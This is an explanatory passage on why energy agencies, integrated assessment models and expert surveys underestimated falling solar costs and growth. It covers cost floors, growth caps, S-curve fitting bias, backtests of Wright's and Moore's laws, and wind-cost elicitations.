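Each of the ten technologies above starts with a 20% chance of rapid growth, or odds of 1 to 4. If a technology headed for rapid growth has a 90% chance of a strong year, and any other has a 30% chance, each strong year triples those odds. After three strong years they are 27 to 4, a probability of 87%, and after five they are 243 to 4, or 98%. A forecaster who still says 20% at that point is ignoring the evidence, even if the original estimate was reasonable.

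Luck and selection are a poor explanation for ten years of flat solar projections. They can produce long runs of errors if growth has a real chance of ending every year and people remember the technology that happened to survive. Growth can be interrupted, as it was in China's solar slump in 2026. But a flat projection makes sense as a central estimate only if growth is at least as likely to stop immediately as to continue. If the chance of stopping were 50% a year, only about one technology in a thousand would keep growing for ten years, and nobody publishes annual outlooks for a thousand energy technologies.

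Similarly, even if critics of nuclear power picked it because it disappointed, that does not explain why the IAEA's forecasts stayed too high after growth had slowed and the agency had already cut them sharply several times. Nordhaus and Durlauf's explanation, that forecasters absorb news too slowly, fits the errors on both nuclear and solar power, whereas general caution about technology fits only the errors on solar.

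## How energy models built in high costs and slow growth

Part of the error in solar forecasts comes from assumptions in the models. Many long-run energy projections come from integrated assessment models, which link the economy, the energy system and the climate. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, uses them heavily. These models calculate which technologies the world would build under a given climate policy, usually by finding the cheapest mix, so they project too little solar power when its assumed cost is too high.

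*Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) collects 2,905 projections of how fast the investment cost of solar systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. Nine modelling teams had produced them for AMPERE, a project that compared integrated assessment models. The projected fall averaged 2.6% a year and was below 6% in every case. The cost actually fell by 15% a year.

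| Yearly fall in cost | Cost in 2020 (2010 = 100) | Projection ÷ outcome | Log error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6% (average projection) | 77 | 3.9 | +1.36 |
| 6% (above every projection) | 54 | 2.7 | +1.01 |
| 10% (trend for solar modules, 1980–2013) | 35 | 1.8 | +0.57 |
| 15% (outcome) | 20 | 1.0 | 0 |

The average projection was therefore 3.9 times too high by the end of the decade. Solar costs fell unusually fast in those years, so a projection that continued the earlier trend would also have been 1.8 times too high. But more than half of the log error came from assuming that costs would fall far more slowly than before.

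The AMPERE teams did not offer their projections as predictions. Weak policy assumptions cannot explain the gap, though, because some scenarios had very ambitious climate policies. The teams also reported their results in 2014, when part of the fall had already happened, although their calculations started from 2010. However, the 2,905 projections are much weaker evidence than the same number of independent projections would be. Each team contributed over 300 on average, many of which must have shared the same cost assumptions, and all of them covered the same decade.

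### Newer studies compared with market costs

To check whether later studies did better, Xiao, Junne and colleagues (2021), in *Plummeting costs of renewables*, compared the cost assumptions in scenario studies published from 2015 onwards with market data. A large solar plant cost $1,210 per kilowatt on average in 2018, and about half of the scenarios assumed more than that. The studies' average assumptions for 2050 ranged from about $300 to $1,600 per kilowatt, so the highest was a third above the 2018 average.

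The comparison looks worse for levelised cost, the average cost of each unit of electricity over a plant's life, including financing. Only one study, by Greenpeace, projected a cost for solar power in 2050 below the prices developers were already bidding in auctions. Auction prices are a harsh standard because, as Xiao and colleagues acknowledge, companies may bid too low to win market share, and the early auctions took place in particularly sunny countries.

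Four years later, *Are we too pessimistic?*, by Vatankhah Ghadim, Haas and colleagues, compared over 150 scenarios from 40 newer studies with market costs. The studies mostly started from realistic current costs but assumed slow declines. Most of their projected costs for 2050 were close to actual costs in 2024, especially for large solar plants and batteries.

The US National Renewable Energy Laboratory's forecasts illustrate both the improvement and the delay. In 2015 the laboratory projected that a large American solar plant would cost $1,500 per kilowatt in 2050. In its 2024 edition it projected $700 for the same year, 53% less. The forecast for 2050 therefore fell by an average of 8% a year, though two editions are not enough to tell whether every revision lowered it.

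The claim that solar has already reached its projected 2050 cost depends on the estimate of its current cost. Vatankhah Ghadim and colleagues put the world average at about $500 per kilowatt at the end of 2023. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (Baumgärtner and Farmer, 2026) gives typical 2023 costs of $260 for the panels and $300 to $900 for everything else, or at least $560 in total. If $500 is too low, the projections are less pessimistic than they seem. The average projections for 2050 also vary widely, from $160 to $630, and the low end would still be well below today's cost.

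Other technologies fit the pattern less well. Projected investment costs for offshore wind were close to market costs, and electricity from rooftop solar cost more than the highest projections. Xiao and colleagues found two studies, one Chinese and one Indian, that assumed offshore wind would be much cheaper than it turned out to be. Some of the highest projections also covered more items. One study's levelised costs included transmission and storage, and the American laboratory's battery costs included land and permits.

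The two reviews share two authors, Mengzhu Xiao and Jannik Haas, so they are not fully independent. Christian Breyer, whose group projects far more solar than the IEA does, also co-wrote the later one.

### Floor costs and limits on growth

Modellers put limits on costs and growth to solve a real problem. Under Wright's law, solar power gets cheaper as the world builds more of it, and a model that searches for the cheapest energy mix builds more solar as it gets cheaper. Suppose that a 1% fall in cost raises cumulative production by ε%, and let b be the exponent in Wright's law. If some outside improvement cuts the cost by 1%, the total cut after all the rounds of feedback is approximately

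1 / (1 − b × ε) per cent

With b = 0.32 and ε = 2, the total is 2.8%. If ε is above about 3.1, each round of cost cuts is larger than the last and the process does not converge. Cost-minimising models can easily exceed that threshold because they switch to whichever technology is cheapest. Many also assume perfect foresight, so they count the future savings from building expensive panels today. As Way and colleagues explain, such a model needs limits to stop it from building solar and wind faster than is physically or socially plausible.

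Growth in solar and wind has to slow eventually. Baumgärtner and Farmer calculate that, at current growth rates, the two would provide all of the world's useful energy by around 2036. Nobody knows where the limits are, so modellers have had to guess.

One common limit is a floor cost, a level below which a technology's modelled cost cannot fall. Suppose that solar follows Wright's law, with its cost falling 20% for each doubling of cumulative production, that cumulative production grows by 30% a year, and that a modeller sets the floor at half of today's cost. The floor has no effect for the first eight years, so the error is hard to notice early on. After that the modelled cost stays flat, and by year 16 it is 1.9 times what it would be without the floor.

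Way and colleagues collected the floor costs, or assumed minimum costs, that modellers had reported between 1997 and 2020. Actual solar costs had repeatedly fallen below these floors. The researchers knew of no evidence that supported cost floors and left them out of their own forecasts.

The other common limit is a cap on how fast the world can build a technology, which also raises projected costs. Suppose the learning rate is 20%, meaning that cost falls by 20% with each doubling of cumulative production. If cumulative production actually grows by 30% a year for ten years, it rises almost 14-fold and the cost falls by 57%. If a model caps that growth at 10% a year, production rises only 2.6-fold and the cost falls by 26%. The projected cost is then 1.7 times the actual cost, even though the modeller used the right learning rate and no cost floor.

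A cost floor can only raise projected costs, and a cap on growth can only lower projected growth. A floor set too high raises the projected cost, but one set too low never takes effect, so the two errors don't cancel out. Even if modellers' guesses about the true floor were right on average, their cost projections would be too high on average. For the same reason, caps on growth would make growth projections too low on average.

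The AMPERE projections suggest that such limits mattered. With a learning rate of 20%, a cost decline of 2.6% a year corresponds to cumulative production growing only 2.3-fold in a decade. But solar output had been growing by an average of 44% a year for 30 years, doubling about every two years. A model with that learning rate could produce such a slow cost decline only by holding back growth, setting a minimum cost, or both.

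This evidence is still indirect. Koomey recalled similar limits on wind in the EIA's model in the 1990s, but the best test would be to remove the limits from a model and run it again. Way and colleagues did not do this, but proposed that others try softening the limits. They call the limits a likely and important cause, and their evidence does not support a stronger claim. Removing the limits might also expose other faults that the limits had masked, such as a model's tendency to switch all at once to the cheapest technology.

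### Old prices, discount rates and fixed cost paths

Other errors come from the numbers modellers put in. The simplest is an out-of-date starting cost. If solar costs fall by 12% a year and a study uses five-year-old prices, its starting cost is 1.9 times too high. Even if the study assumes the correct rate of decline, its costs remain 1.9 times too high in every later year. This is a constant log error of +0.64, whereas the error from a wrong rate of decline grows with the forecast horizon.

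The IEA's battery projection in the later review had this fault. It applied a learning rate of 16%, which Vatankhah Ghadim and colleagues considered reasonable, to battery costs from 2015. Old numbers can also pass from one study to another, which makes their age harder to see. A study published in 2021 took its European solar costs from an earlier study, which had taken them from a 2015 report.

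Xiao and colleagues suggest two reasons for the delay. Gathering data, building a model and getting the results through review take time, and reviewers sometimes object to very low cost estimates as unrealistic. A researcher who expects that objection has a reason to choose a higher estimate. Outsiders often could not check these choices, because only 4 of the 21 studies explained their cost forecasting methods.

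Discount rates affect the levelised cost. A discount rate represents the yearly return that lenders and investors require, and it matters a great deal for solar and wind because nearly all of the spending comes before the plant produces anything. Baumgärtner and Farmer write the levelised cost as

L = I × (C + γ) / Y

where I is the investment per kilowatt, C is the share of it that the owner must pay back each year, γ is the yearly running cost as a share of the investment, and Y is the electricity that each kilowatt produces in a year. The discount rate enters through C. Take a solar plant that costs $800 per kilowatt, lasts 25 years, produces 1,200 kilowatt-hours a year per kilowatt and has running costs of 1%. Its electricity costs $54 per megawatt-hour at a discount rate of 5% and $80 at 10%.

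Vatankhah Ghadim and colleagues found both of those rates in studies of Europe, and rates of 7% and 18% in studies of Iran. Some of the difference is defensible, because the 7% came from a national development plan and governments can accept lower returns than private investors. But many studies used one rate for every technology and region without justifying it.

Arbitrary discount rates increase the spread between studies more than they bias the average. Xiao and colleagues cite costs of capital of 28% in Brazil and 29% in Madagascar, so a study that uses one moderate rate for the whole world will make solar look too cheap in such countries. Discount rates also cannot explain the AMPERE error, because AMPERE projected investment costs, which do not include them. They matter more for the comparison with auction prices. According to research that Xiao and colleagues cite, cheaper finance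 accounted for 40% of the fall in the levelised costs of solar and onshore wind since about 2000, so a forecaster who missed that part of the fall was wrong about interest rates rather than technology.

In many models, the modeller also enters a cost for each future year, and that cost stays the same however much solar capacity the scenario includes. At a learning rate of 20%, a scenario with ten times the cumulative production of another should have costs about half as high. With a fixed cost path, both scenarios have the same unit costs, which makes rapid growth look much more expensive than it would be.

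Fixing the cost path in advance does not necessarily make a forecast pessimistic, because the error depends on how steep a path the modeller chooses. Moore's law is also a fixed path, and Way and colleagues reached similar conclusions when they repeated their analysis with it. In their own method, they specify how much solar the world builds and calculate the cost from that, which prevents small errors in cost and deployment from amplifying each other. But it also means they do not forecast deployment, which is the hardest part of what the integrated assessment models attempt.

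### Starting costs in recent scenarios, and a floor for wind

Baumgärtner and Farmer's results, from November 2026, are more favorable to the models. They took US investment costs for 2040 from 13 models' scenarios in the database for the IPCC's 2022 report. They then made their own cost forecast for each scenario's level of world capacity. The results differed greatly between solar and wind.

| | Solar | Onshore wind |
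|---|---|---|
| Scenarios compared | 741 | 516 |
| Scenario cost above the median forecast | 85% | 38% |
| The same, after correcting 2020 costs | 25% | not given, but most costs slightly below the median |

For solar, most of the gap came from old input data. Almost all the scenarios overstated the 2020 cost. Baumgärtner and Farmer corrected for this by multiplying each scenario's 2040 cost by the ratio of the actual 2020 cost to the scenario's 2020 cost, which kept the scenario's rate of decline. The share of solar scenarios above their own median forecast then fell from 85% to 25%, and the scenarios were on the whole slightly more optimistic than the forecast. The wind scenarios were slightly optimistic even before the correction.

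This is good evidence that recent models no longer assume an unreasonably slow fall in solar costs after 2020, but it is weaker evidence about older models. Many of the scenarios date from before 2020, so their "2020 cost" was itself a projection. If a scenario from 2015 had solar costs falling too slowly until 2020, the correction removes that error as if it were only outdated data.

The comparison also cannot detect a cap on growth. If a cap leaves a scenario with little solar in 2040, Baumgärtner and Farmer forecast the cost of that same small amount, so the two costs may agree. Some of the scenarios had less solar capacity in 2040 than the world already has. Wagenvoort (2026), in *A brief exploration of S-curves*, found that too many of the IPCC scenarios have slow solar growth. His median forecast for solar output in 2050 is about 80 petawatt-hours (80 trillion kilowatt-hours) a year.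 That is more than in nearly all of the scenarios and roughly equal to all the useful energy the world consumes today.

That forecast is very uncertain, with a 90% range from 13 to 470 petawatt-hours. For wind, Wagenvoort's median forecast is lower than many of the scenarios, so the models may be too optimistic about wind but too pessimistic about solar.

Wind also provides some support for floor costs. Baumgärtner and Farmer split the investment cost into the main equipment (solar panels or wind turbines) and everything else, such as foundations, installation and permits. For solar, both parts have fallen by about 12% a year. Wind turbine costs have fallen by about 4% a year, but the other costs of a wind farm have not fallen in almost three decades.

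Suppose a wind farm costs $1,400 per kilowatt, half of it for the turbine. If the turbine gets 4% cheaper each year and the other costs stay the same, the total after 25 years is $952. Wind investment costs have fallen by about 3% a year overall, and extending that trend would give a forecast of $654, which is less than the $700 for the other costs alone. Baumgärtner and Farmer expect wind power to cost about $43 per megawatt-hour in 2050 and eventually to approach a floor of about $35. They expect solar to reach about $8 by 2050, or $12 to $15 if its growth slows as in plausible scenarios for replacing fossil fuels.

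Farmer was also an author of the 2022 study, which reported no known evidence for floor costs. The new floor is based on measured costs that stopped falling, whereas modellers had mostly guessed the older ones. These costs probably stopped falling because turbines have grown, which makes them harder to install, while solar panels have stayed about the same size. The new floor could still prove wrong if builders find cheaper ways to put up turbines.

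The older floors on solar costs were perhaps defensible when modellers chose them. It was reasonable to suspect that labour and construction would not get cheaper as fast as panels, and the data on those other costs begin only in 2000. But by the 2010s modellers could have seen that those costs were falling too.

### Why early S-curves end too low

Instead of using these models, a forecaster can fit an S-curve to the growth so far. But Wagenvoort found that the usual fitting methods tend to underestimate the ceiling when only the beginning of the curve is visible, and that this bias can persist even after 30% of the curve has appeared.

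Early data fit a low ceiling reached soon about as well as a high one reached late. The size of this trade-off is easier to see after rearranging the logistic formula for a quantity N with ceiling K, early growth rate r and midpoint m:

−ln(K/N − 1) = r(t − m)

With the right ceiling, the left-hand side forms a straight line that crosses zero at the midpoint, m. If a forecaster uses a ceiling that is only a fraction a of the right one, early data still form an almost straight line with nearly the same slope, r, but it crosses zero at about m + ln(a)/r. With a = 0.4 and r = 0.3 per year, the estimated midpoint is about three years too early.

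The trade-off explains why the estimates are so uncertain, but not why they tend to be too low. Wagenvoort showed this downward bias by simulation. He generated 10,000 artificial curves with a known ceiling and small random errors, and fitted each one using 50 yearly observations. The table shows the results when the last observation was at 5% of the ceiling.

| Method | Median estimate ÷ true ceiling | Middle half of estimates |
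|---|---|---|
| Fitting the rearranged formula | 0.4 | 0.20 to 0.55 |
| Fitting the original curve by least squares | 0.7 | 0.2 to 20 |
| Rearranged formula with Wagenvoort's correction | about 1 | about 0.6 to 1.25 |

When Wagenvoort fitted the original curve to simulated data using ordinary least squares, the typical estimate was too low, but a few enormous estimates made the average forecast too high. The method's assumptions did not match the errors in the data. He also got low estimates when he matched the method to the errors, and when he used a different S-curve.

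The bias could lead forecasters to revise their estimates upward repeatedly even if they weren't being cautious. At a growth rate of 0.3, a technology takes about eight years to go from 5% to 35% of its ceiling. A forecaster who refitted the curve each year during that period would tend to keep raising the estimated ceiling. The bias cannot directly explain the IEA's flat solar projections, which came from a large energy model, but it may affect forecasters who fit curves to check such models.

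Wagenvoort's correction relies on early data giving nearly unbiased estimates of the growth rate and the size of the random errors. The forecaster first fits the curve as usual, then uses those two estimates to simulate many artificial curves with a known ceiling. Fitting these curves at different stages of growth shows how much the fit usually underestimates the ceiling at each stage. The forecaster uses the estimated time to the midpoint to find the stage that best matches the real data, then divides the original ceiling estimate by the average ratio of estimated to true ceiling at that stage. If the original estimate is 400 GW and the ratio is 0.4, the corrected ceiling is 1,000 GW. Finally, the forecaster estimates the growth rate and midpoint again with the new ceiling.

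The method works only if the forecaster knows what kind of random errors the data contain and the errors are fairly small. The main simulations used errors of size 0.1, and the correction became less reliable at 0.2. Wagenvoort estimated an error size of 0.52 for solar.

His corrected forecast has solar capacity growing from 1,852 GW in 2024 to 9,035 GW in 2030. The world added a record 605 GW in 2025, so reaching that total would take about 1,300 GW a year for the next five years, more than twice the record. Because solar additions are now likely to fall in 2026, the corrected forecast will almost certainly be too high.

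## Would simple trend rules have done better? Tests on past data

Backtests can show whether forecasters could have avoided their errors. Farmer and Lafond ran one on solar modules, using one price a year from 1980 to 2013. They calculated the average yearly change across the six prices from 1980 to 1985, extended it to forecast each year from 1986 to 2005, and compared the forecasts with the actual prices. They then moved the six-year window forward one year at a time and repeated the test. This produced 370 forecasts of up to 20 years ahead, each based only on prices up to the year the forecast started from.

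### Tests on cost records

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues tested six forecasting rules on 62 technologies with records of 10 to 39 years. The rules were Moore's law, Wright's law, a rule based on yearly production, and three that combined these or added a delay. They dropped the rule that combined Moore's and Wright's laws because it fitted past data well but forecast badly, a sign of overfitting. The other five rules produced 37,745 forecast errors to compare.

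Wright's law made the most accurate forecasts, and Moore's law was nearly as accurate. For all five rules, the typical forecast was wrong by a factor of about 1.1 after one year, 1.5 after ten and 3 after twenty.

Farmer and Lafond tested only Moore's law, using it to make 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years for 53 technologies. They found no significant bias in forecasts up to 11 years ahead. Over longer periods, costs tended to fall slightly more slowly than the rule predicted, whereas energy models greatly underestimated how fast solar costs would fall.

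*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) tested Wright's law on 51 of the same technologies. Wright's law did only slightly better than Moore's law, even though the test used actual production figures for the forecast years, which no real forecaster would have had. The two rules perform alike because cumulative production usually grows so smoothly that forecasting from it is much like forecasting from the passage of time. When production grows by 10% a year, the growth of the cumulative total fluctuates only about a fifth as much as the growth of production itself.

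Knowing later production can still be a big advantage when forecasting a single technology. In Lafond and colleagues' data, cumulative solar production grew about 24-fold per decade. A forecaster who expected yearly sales to stay flat would have predicted costs twice as high as the actual costs after ten years, even with the right learning rate. Moore's law needs no production forecast, so its results are better evidence of what a forecaster could have achieved at the time. But Moore's law may have done well partly because production kept growing exponentially in most of these records. Nagy and colleagues note that their database has too few exceptions to this pattern to tell the two laws apart.

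Way and colleagues report that this research covered roughly 6,000 forecasts for 50 technologies, up to 20 years ahead, and that the errors closely matched what theory predicted. Their summary adds no independent evidence to the earlier tests. They also ran new backtests of Wright's law, again using actual later production. For solar, wind and batteries, most outcomes fell within the 95% ranges. Forecasts for electrolysers, which make hydrogen from water, were less accurate because the record was short and erratic.

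The samples are a more serious weakness. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen over the full record, including nuclear power, crude oil and cane sugar. A forecaster with six years of data could not have known which to drop. Selecting on the outcome in this way probably makes trends look more durable than they are.

Of the 53 technologies that remained, 39 were chemicals or metals, many from a single book published in 1972. Longer records also produce far more forecasts. American milk, with 79 years of data, accounts for 1,270 of the 6,391 forecasts, and DNA sequencing for 28. Farmer and Lafond got similar results when they gave each technology equal weight, and when they randomly removed half the technologies. But only five of the 53 became cheaper by more than 12% a year: transistors, memory chips, hard disks, laser diodes and DNA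 sequencing. The tests therefore provide much more evidence about technologies that improve slowly than about those that institutions misjudged most.

Farmer also co-wrote all four studies. An earlier test by Stephan Alberth, which Lafond and colleagues cite, found Wright's law far better than a time trend, so the near-tie between the two rules may depend on the data and method.

### How large an error to expect

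A trend rule is more useful if the forecaster knows how wrong it is likely to be. Farmer and Lafond derived this from a simple model. Let y be the natural logarithm of the cost. Each year it changes by a steady amount μ, called the drift, plus a random shock with standard deviation K:

y(next year) = y(this year) + μ + shock

This is a random walk with drift. After a shock, the cost continues from its new level and does not return to the old trend line.

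The forecaster estimates the drift as the average of the last m yearly changes and extends it t years from the latest cost. The forecast can then go wrong in two ways:

- Shocks will occur in each of the next t years. Each has variance K², and if they are independent their variances add up to K²t.
- The estimated drift is slightly wrong. An average of m changes has variance K²/m. Over t years the mistake grows t times as large, so its variance grows by t², to K²t²/m.

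Past shocks cause the second error and future shocks cause the first, so the two are independent and their variances add:

error variance ≈ K²(t + t²/m)

For solar modules, K is about 0.15. With 20 yearly changes and a ten-year forecast, the variance is 0.0225 × (10 + 5), or about 0.34. The standard error is the square root, 0.58, or a factor of 1.8 in either direction. About two outcomes in three should fall within that range.

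In the backtests, however, squared errors were about twice as large as this model predicts. Farmer and Lafond explained the difference by letting part of each year's shock, θ, carry over into the next year. Shocks in the same direction then tend to come together, so they cancel less, and the past trend becomes a less reliable guide. The error variance becomes

K² × [(1 + 2(m − 1)θ/m + θ²)(t + t²/m) − 2θ] / (1 + θ²)

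A carry-over of 63% matched the observed errors best. The table shows its effect with K = 0.15 and m = 20.

| Years ahead | Standard error, independent shocks | Factor either way | Standard error, 63% carry-over | Factor either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 1.2 | 0.15 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 0.38 | 1.5 | 0.49 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0.58 | 1.8 | 0.78 | 2.2 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 2.6 | 1.28 | 3.6 |

Farmer and Lafond chose the 63% to fit the same errors they were trying to explain, and estimating it from the individual cost records gave only about 25%. Still, that single value fitted the errors at nearly all horizons from 1 to 20 years, which would be unlikely if the model were badly wrong.

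They also made a real forecast, which we can now check. They expected the price of solar modules, which was $0.82 per watt in 2013, to keep falling by about 10% a year, reaching $0.30 in 2023 (in 2013 dollars). Baumgärtner and Farmer's typical figure for 2023 is $0.26, so the forecast was about 15% too high, or more if their figure is in 2023 dollars. Either way, the error is well within the expected range.

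### Forecasting growth instead of cost

The agencies' most famous errors were in forecasting how much solar capacity the world would build. Wagenvoort and three co-authors, including Farmer and Lafond, backtested forecasts of this kind. They collected 1,362 records of how technologies spread and selected 120, covering technologies from canals to mobile phones. In each, the technology had reached at least 80% of its estimated ceiling, so they could compare early forecasts with nearly the whole growth curve.

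They used an S-curve on which growth slows earlier than on the logistic curve:

growth rate = k × (1 − s^(2/3))

Here k is the initial growth rate and s is the share of the ceiling reached. The logistic curve has an exponent of 1 instead of 2/3. At half the ceiling, growth has slowed to 37% of its initial rate on this curve and to 50% on the logistic.

The ceiling is hard to estimate from early data, so the method starts with a broad range of plausible ceilings and growth rates, then gives more weight to those that fit the data. It produces a range of forecasts with probabilities.

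Of the 120 technologies, 68 had enough early data for a forecast made when they had reached 5% of their ceiling. The table shows the median error as a factor. The Gompertz curve is another common S-curve, on which growth slows from the start.

| Level forecast, as share of ceiling | Wagenvoort's curve | Logistic | Gompertz |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| 25% | 2.5 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| 50% | 2.8 | 3.4 | 3.0 |
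| 70% | 2.7 | 3.4 | 3.6 |
| 100% | 2.4 | 2.6 | 3.2 |

Wagenvoort describes the forecasts as typically accurate to within a factor of two, but the median error is closer to a factor of 2.5 for most of the curve. The forecasts were only slightly too low overall, with a median log error of −0.07, compared with −0.64 for the Gompertz curve. This is an improvement on ordinary S-curve fits, which tend to put the ceiling too low.

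Wagenvoort also checked whether the forecast ranges were well calibrated, meaning that 10% of outcomes should fall below the 10th percentile, half below the median, and so on. At first the ranges didn't extend high enough, so too many technologies grew beyond them. The largest gap between a forecast percentile and the actual share of outcomes below it averaged 23 percentage points across forecasts made at four stages of growth. Widening the ranges, especially upwards, cut this average to 13 points.

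He chose the amount of widening using the same 120 technologies he tested it on, which could have made the result look better than it was. But the gaps hardly changed when he left out each technology in turn, set the widening from the others and tested it on the one left out. A remaining gap of 13 points could be due to chance in a sample of this size.

The test still benefits from hindsight. He used the full records to choose the exponent of 2/3, and a forecaster at the time would not have known that a technology had reached 5% of its ceiling. More importantly, a technology that stalled early and disappeared could not have been in the sample. The ranges are therefore calibrated for technologies that succeed, and are probably too optimistic for a new one that might not.

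### When trends break

Trends sometimes break, as several do in Farmer and Lafond's data. Their error ranges already allow for breaks as common as those in the sample, but technologies that improve faster also tend to be less predictable. K, which measures how much the yearly rate of change varies, is 0.83 for DNA sequencing, more than five times its value for solar modules.

Extending the 2001–2015 trend in the cost of sequencing a genome would have given about $3 in 2022, when the actual cost was around $500. With K = 0.83, m = 14 and t = 7, the standard error is 2.7 on a natural log scale, or a factor of 15 either way, even with independent shocks. The forecast was too low by a factor of about 170, which is just within two standard errors, but a range that wide is almost useless for setting a budget.

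Growth trends can be even less dependable than cost trends. Farmer and Lafond remarked that production seems more likely than cost to deviate from an exponential trend. As an illustration, they still extrapolated solar energy's growth and found that it could supply 20% of the world's energy by 2027. Wagenvoort's figures put solar at about 1.9 of roughly 80 petawatt-hours of useful energy in 2024, or 2.4%. Even with 30% growth a year, it would reach only about 5% by 2027, so the extrapolation was too high by a factor of almost four.

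Trend rules would not have corrected the IAEA's nuclear forecasts of the 1970s. Wagenvoort uses nuclear power as a hard test because it grew rapidly in that decade before accidents and regulation slowed it. An S-curve fitted to the early data would have missed the slowdown, as the IAEA did.

A cost trend might have helped more. In Farmer and Lafond's data, US nuclear costs rose by about 14% a year, while forecasters underestimated costs by roughly a factor of three for several decades. Extending the trend would have corrected some of that error, although it is unclear how much of the record existed in 1975. Following a trend can therefore make a forecast less favourable to a new technology.

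### Trend rules compared with the agencies

The evidence that a simple trend rule would have beaten the forecasters is strongest for solar costs. Continuing the 10% yearly decline would have cut the AMPERE models' average error for 2020 by more than half. But that trend comes from prices up to 2013, so it includes three years of data that a forecaster in 2010 did not have. It also covers only modules, whereas the models projected the cost of whole solar systems.

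The error formula can be used to check how unusual the models' projections were. With 30 years of data and a 63% carry-over, the standard error for a ten-year solar forecast is about 0.74. The average projection was roughly one standard error above the trend. That would be a defensible guess for one modelling team, but every projection had costs falling by less than 6% a year. The trend rule would have given a 72% chance that costs would fall faster than in any of them. Even if the trend known in 2010 was only 8% a year, the chance would have been about 60%. Limits such as floor costs had ruled out this outcome, even though past evidence made it the more likely one.

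Way and colleagues mention a Wright's-law forecast of 2020 solar costs, published in 2010, that was far more accurate than any IEA or model projection made at the time. That is only one forecast, and people are more likely to remember successful ones. But trend rules were not wildly optimistic about energy in general. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024) describes a 2021 comparison on six energy technologies in which both trend rules and expert surveys predicted slower cost falls than occurred.

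How much a trend rule improves forecasts of the amount of solar built depends heavily on the horizon. The IEA's flat 2018 projection was six times too low for 2025. Extending solar's long-run growth of 44% a year from 100 GW in 2018 would have given about 1,280 GW, which is only 2.1 times too high.

If the world adds about 540 GW in 2026, as the IEA's latest forecast implies, the flat projection for that year will be too low by a factor of 5.4 and the exponential one too high by a factor of 3.4. If additions then stay at 540 GW, the exponential projection will be the worse of the two by 2028.

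## Expert judgement: surveys of specialists and experiments on exponential growth

If energy models went wrong only because of the limits that modellers built into them, specialists who make estimates without a model should do better. Researchers can test this with expert elicitations, structured surveys in which specialists give numerical estimates and uncertainty ranges. The technique is common in energy research, but few studies have compared the estimates with what happened.

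### Specialists compared with trend rules

In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) compared specialists' forecasts of the costs of six energy technologies with forecasts from trend rules. They took the specialists' forecasts from past surveys and produced trend forecasts starting from various past years, using four methods based on either Wright's law or Moore's law. They scored both sets against actual costs in 2019, at most ten years later.

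Every forecast gave a range from the 5th to the 95th percentile, and the trend rules' ranges contained the 2019 cost much more often than the specialists' ranges. CMCC, an Italian climate research centre that took part in the study, reports in *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* that the trend rules' median forecasts were closer to the actual cost for five of the six technologies.

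Both the specialists and the trend rules were too pessimistic, with median forecasts above the actual cost for five of the six technologies. They made the same kind of error as the energy models, although neither had a floor cost or a cap on growth to push them towards it. Some of the fall in costs probably could not have been predicted from past data, and Meng and colleagues attribute it to policies and market forces that changed the whole energy sector. Only the specialists' error beyond that of the trend rules was clearly avoidable.

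The specialists were also overconfident. In Meng and colleagues' forecasts for 2030, the specialists' ranges were again generally narrower than those from the trend rules. Nemet, Anadon and Verdolini (2016) found in *Quantifying the effects of expert selection and elicitation design on experts’ confidence* that specialists lowered their cost estimates when asked to assume more research funding, but their confidence did not change.

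Six technologies scored in a single year are a small sample, especially because many of the same policies affected their costs. Some of the specialists' ranges contained the outcome, and Meng and colleagues warn against concluding that trend rules are generally better. Rupert Way co-wrote this study and also led the 2022 study that criticised floor costs, so the two are not independent.

A newer comparison, on batteries, found a larger error. *Using learning curves to guide the energy transition* reports that a curve fitted to 1,100 expert forecasts shows battery packs for electric trucks reaching about $100 per kilowatt-hour in 2050. Pack prices fell to that level in 2024. The curve explains only about half of the variation among the forecasts, so some must have been much better than the average.

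### The wind-cost surveys

The best record of specialists' errors comes from two wind power surveys that asked similar questions five years apart. Wiser, Jenni and colleagues' *Expert Elicitation Survey on Future Wind Energy Costs* collected forecasts from 163 specialists in 2015. They expected the levelised cost of wind power to fall by 24–30% by 2030 and 35–41% by 2050, as reported in CleanTechnica's *Wind Energy Costs Set To Continue To Decline, According To Berkeley Lab* (2016).

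The cost of onshore wind fell by 28–36% between 2014 and 2019, about as much in five years as the specialists had expected in sixteen. Their forecast implied a decline of about 2% a year, but the actual decline was 6–9%. Costs also fell below the specialists' low estimate, which they had thought had only a 10% chance of happening.

*Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs* (Wiser, Rand and colleagues, 2021) reported these forecast errors along with new answers from 140 specialists in 2020.

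| | Onshore wind | Offshore wind (fixed to the seabed) |
|---|---|---|
| Actual fall in cost, 2014–2019 | 28–36% | 28–49% |
| Actual fall per doubling of capacity, 2014–2019 | 35–46% | 14–33% |
| Fall per doubling implied by the 2020 answers, to 2035 | 13% | 14% |
| Cost expected for 2050, compared with the 2015 answers | 43% lower | 54% lower |

The specialists in 2020 expected costs to fall by roughly the same percentages as the specialists in 2015 had, but from a much lower starting cost. Motorola's forecasts of mobile subscribers had the same fault.

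For onshore wind, though, the specialists had good reason not to expect costs to keep falling fast, because over the long run they had fallen by only 10–20% for each doubling of capacity. Wright's law would therefore have done no better than the specialists between 2014 and 2019. Even the cautious forecasts of 2020 may prove too optimistic. Berkeley Lab's *Are We Underestimating the Potential for Wind Energy Cost Reductions* (2021) put the average cost of US onshore wind at $35 per megawatt-hour, while Baumgärtner and Farmer's 2026 forecast for 2050 is about $43. The figures may use different prices and interest rates, but they give little reason to expect costs to halve.

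Wiser and colleagues could explain only part of the 2015 error. Respondents had been told to ignore changes in interest rates and materials prices, both of which fell, but these falls accounted for perhaps 5% of the cost of onshore wind. Competitive auctions may have lowered prices more than the specialists expected. Turbines also grew faster than they expected. They thought that a typical European offshore turbine would grow from 3.4 megawatts in 2014 to 11 in 2030, and it had already reached 7 by 2019.

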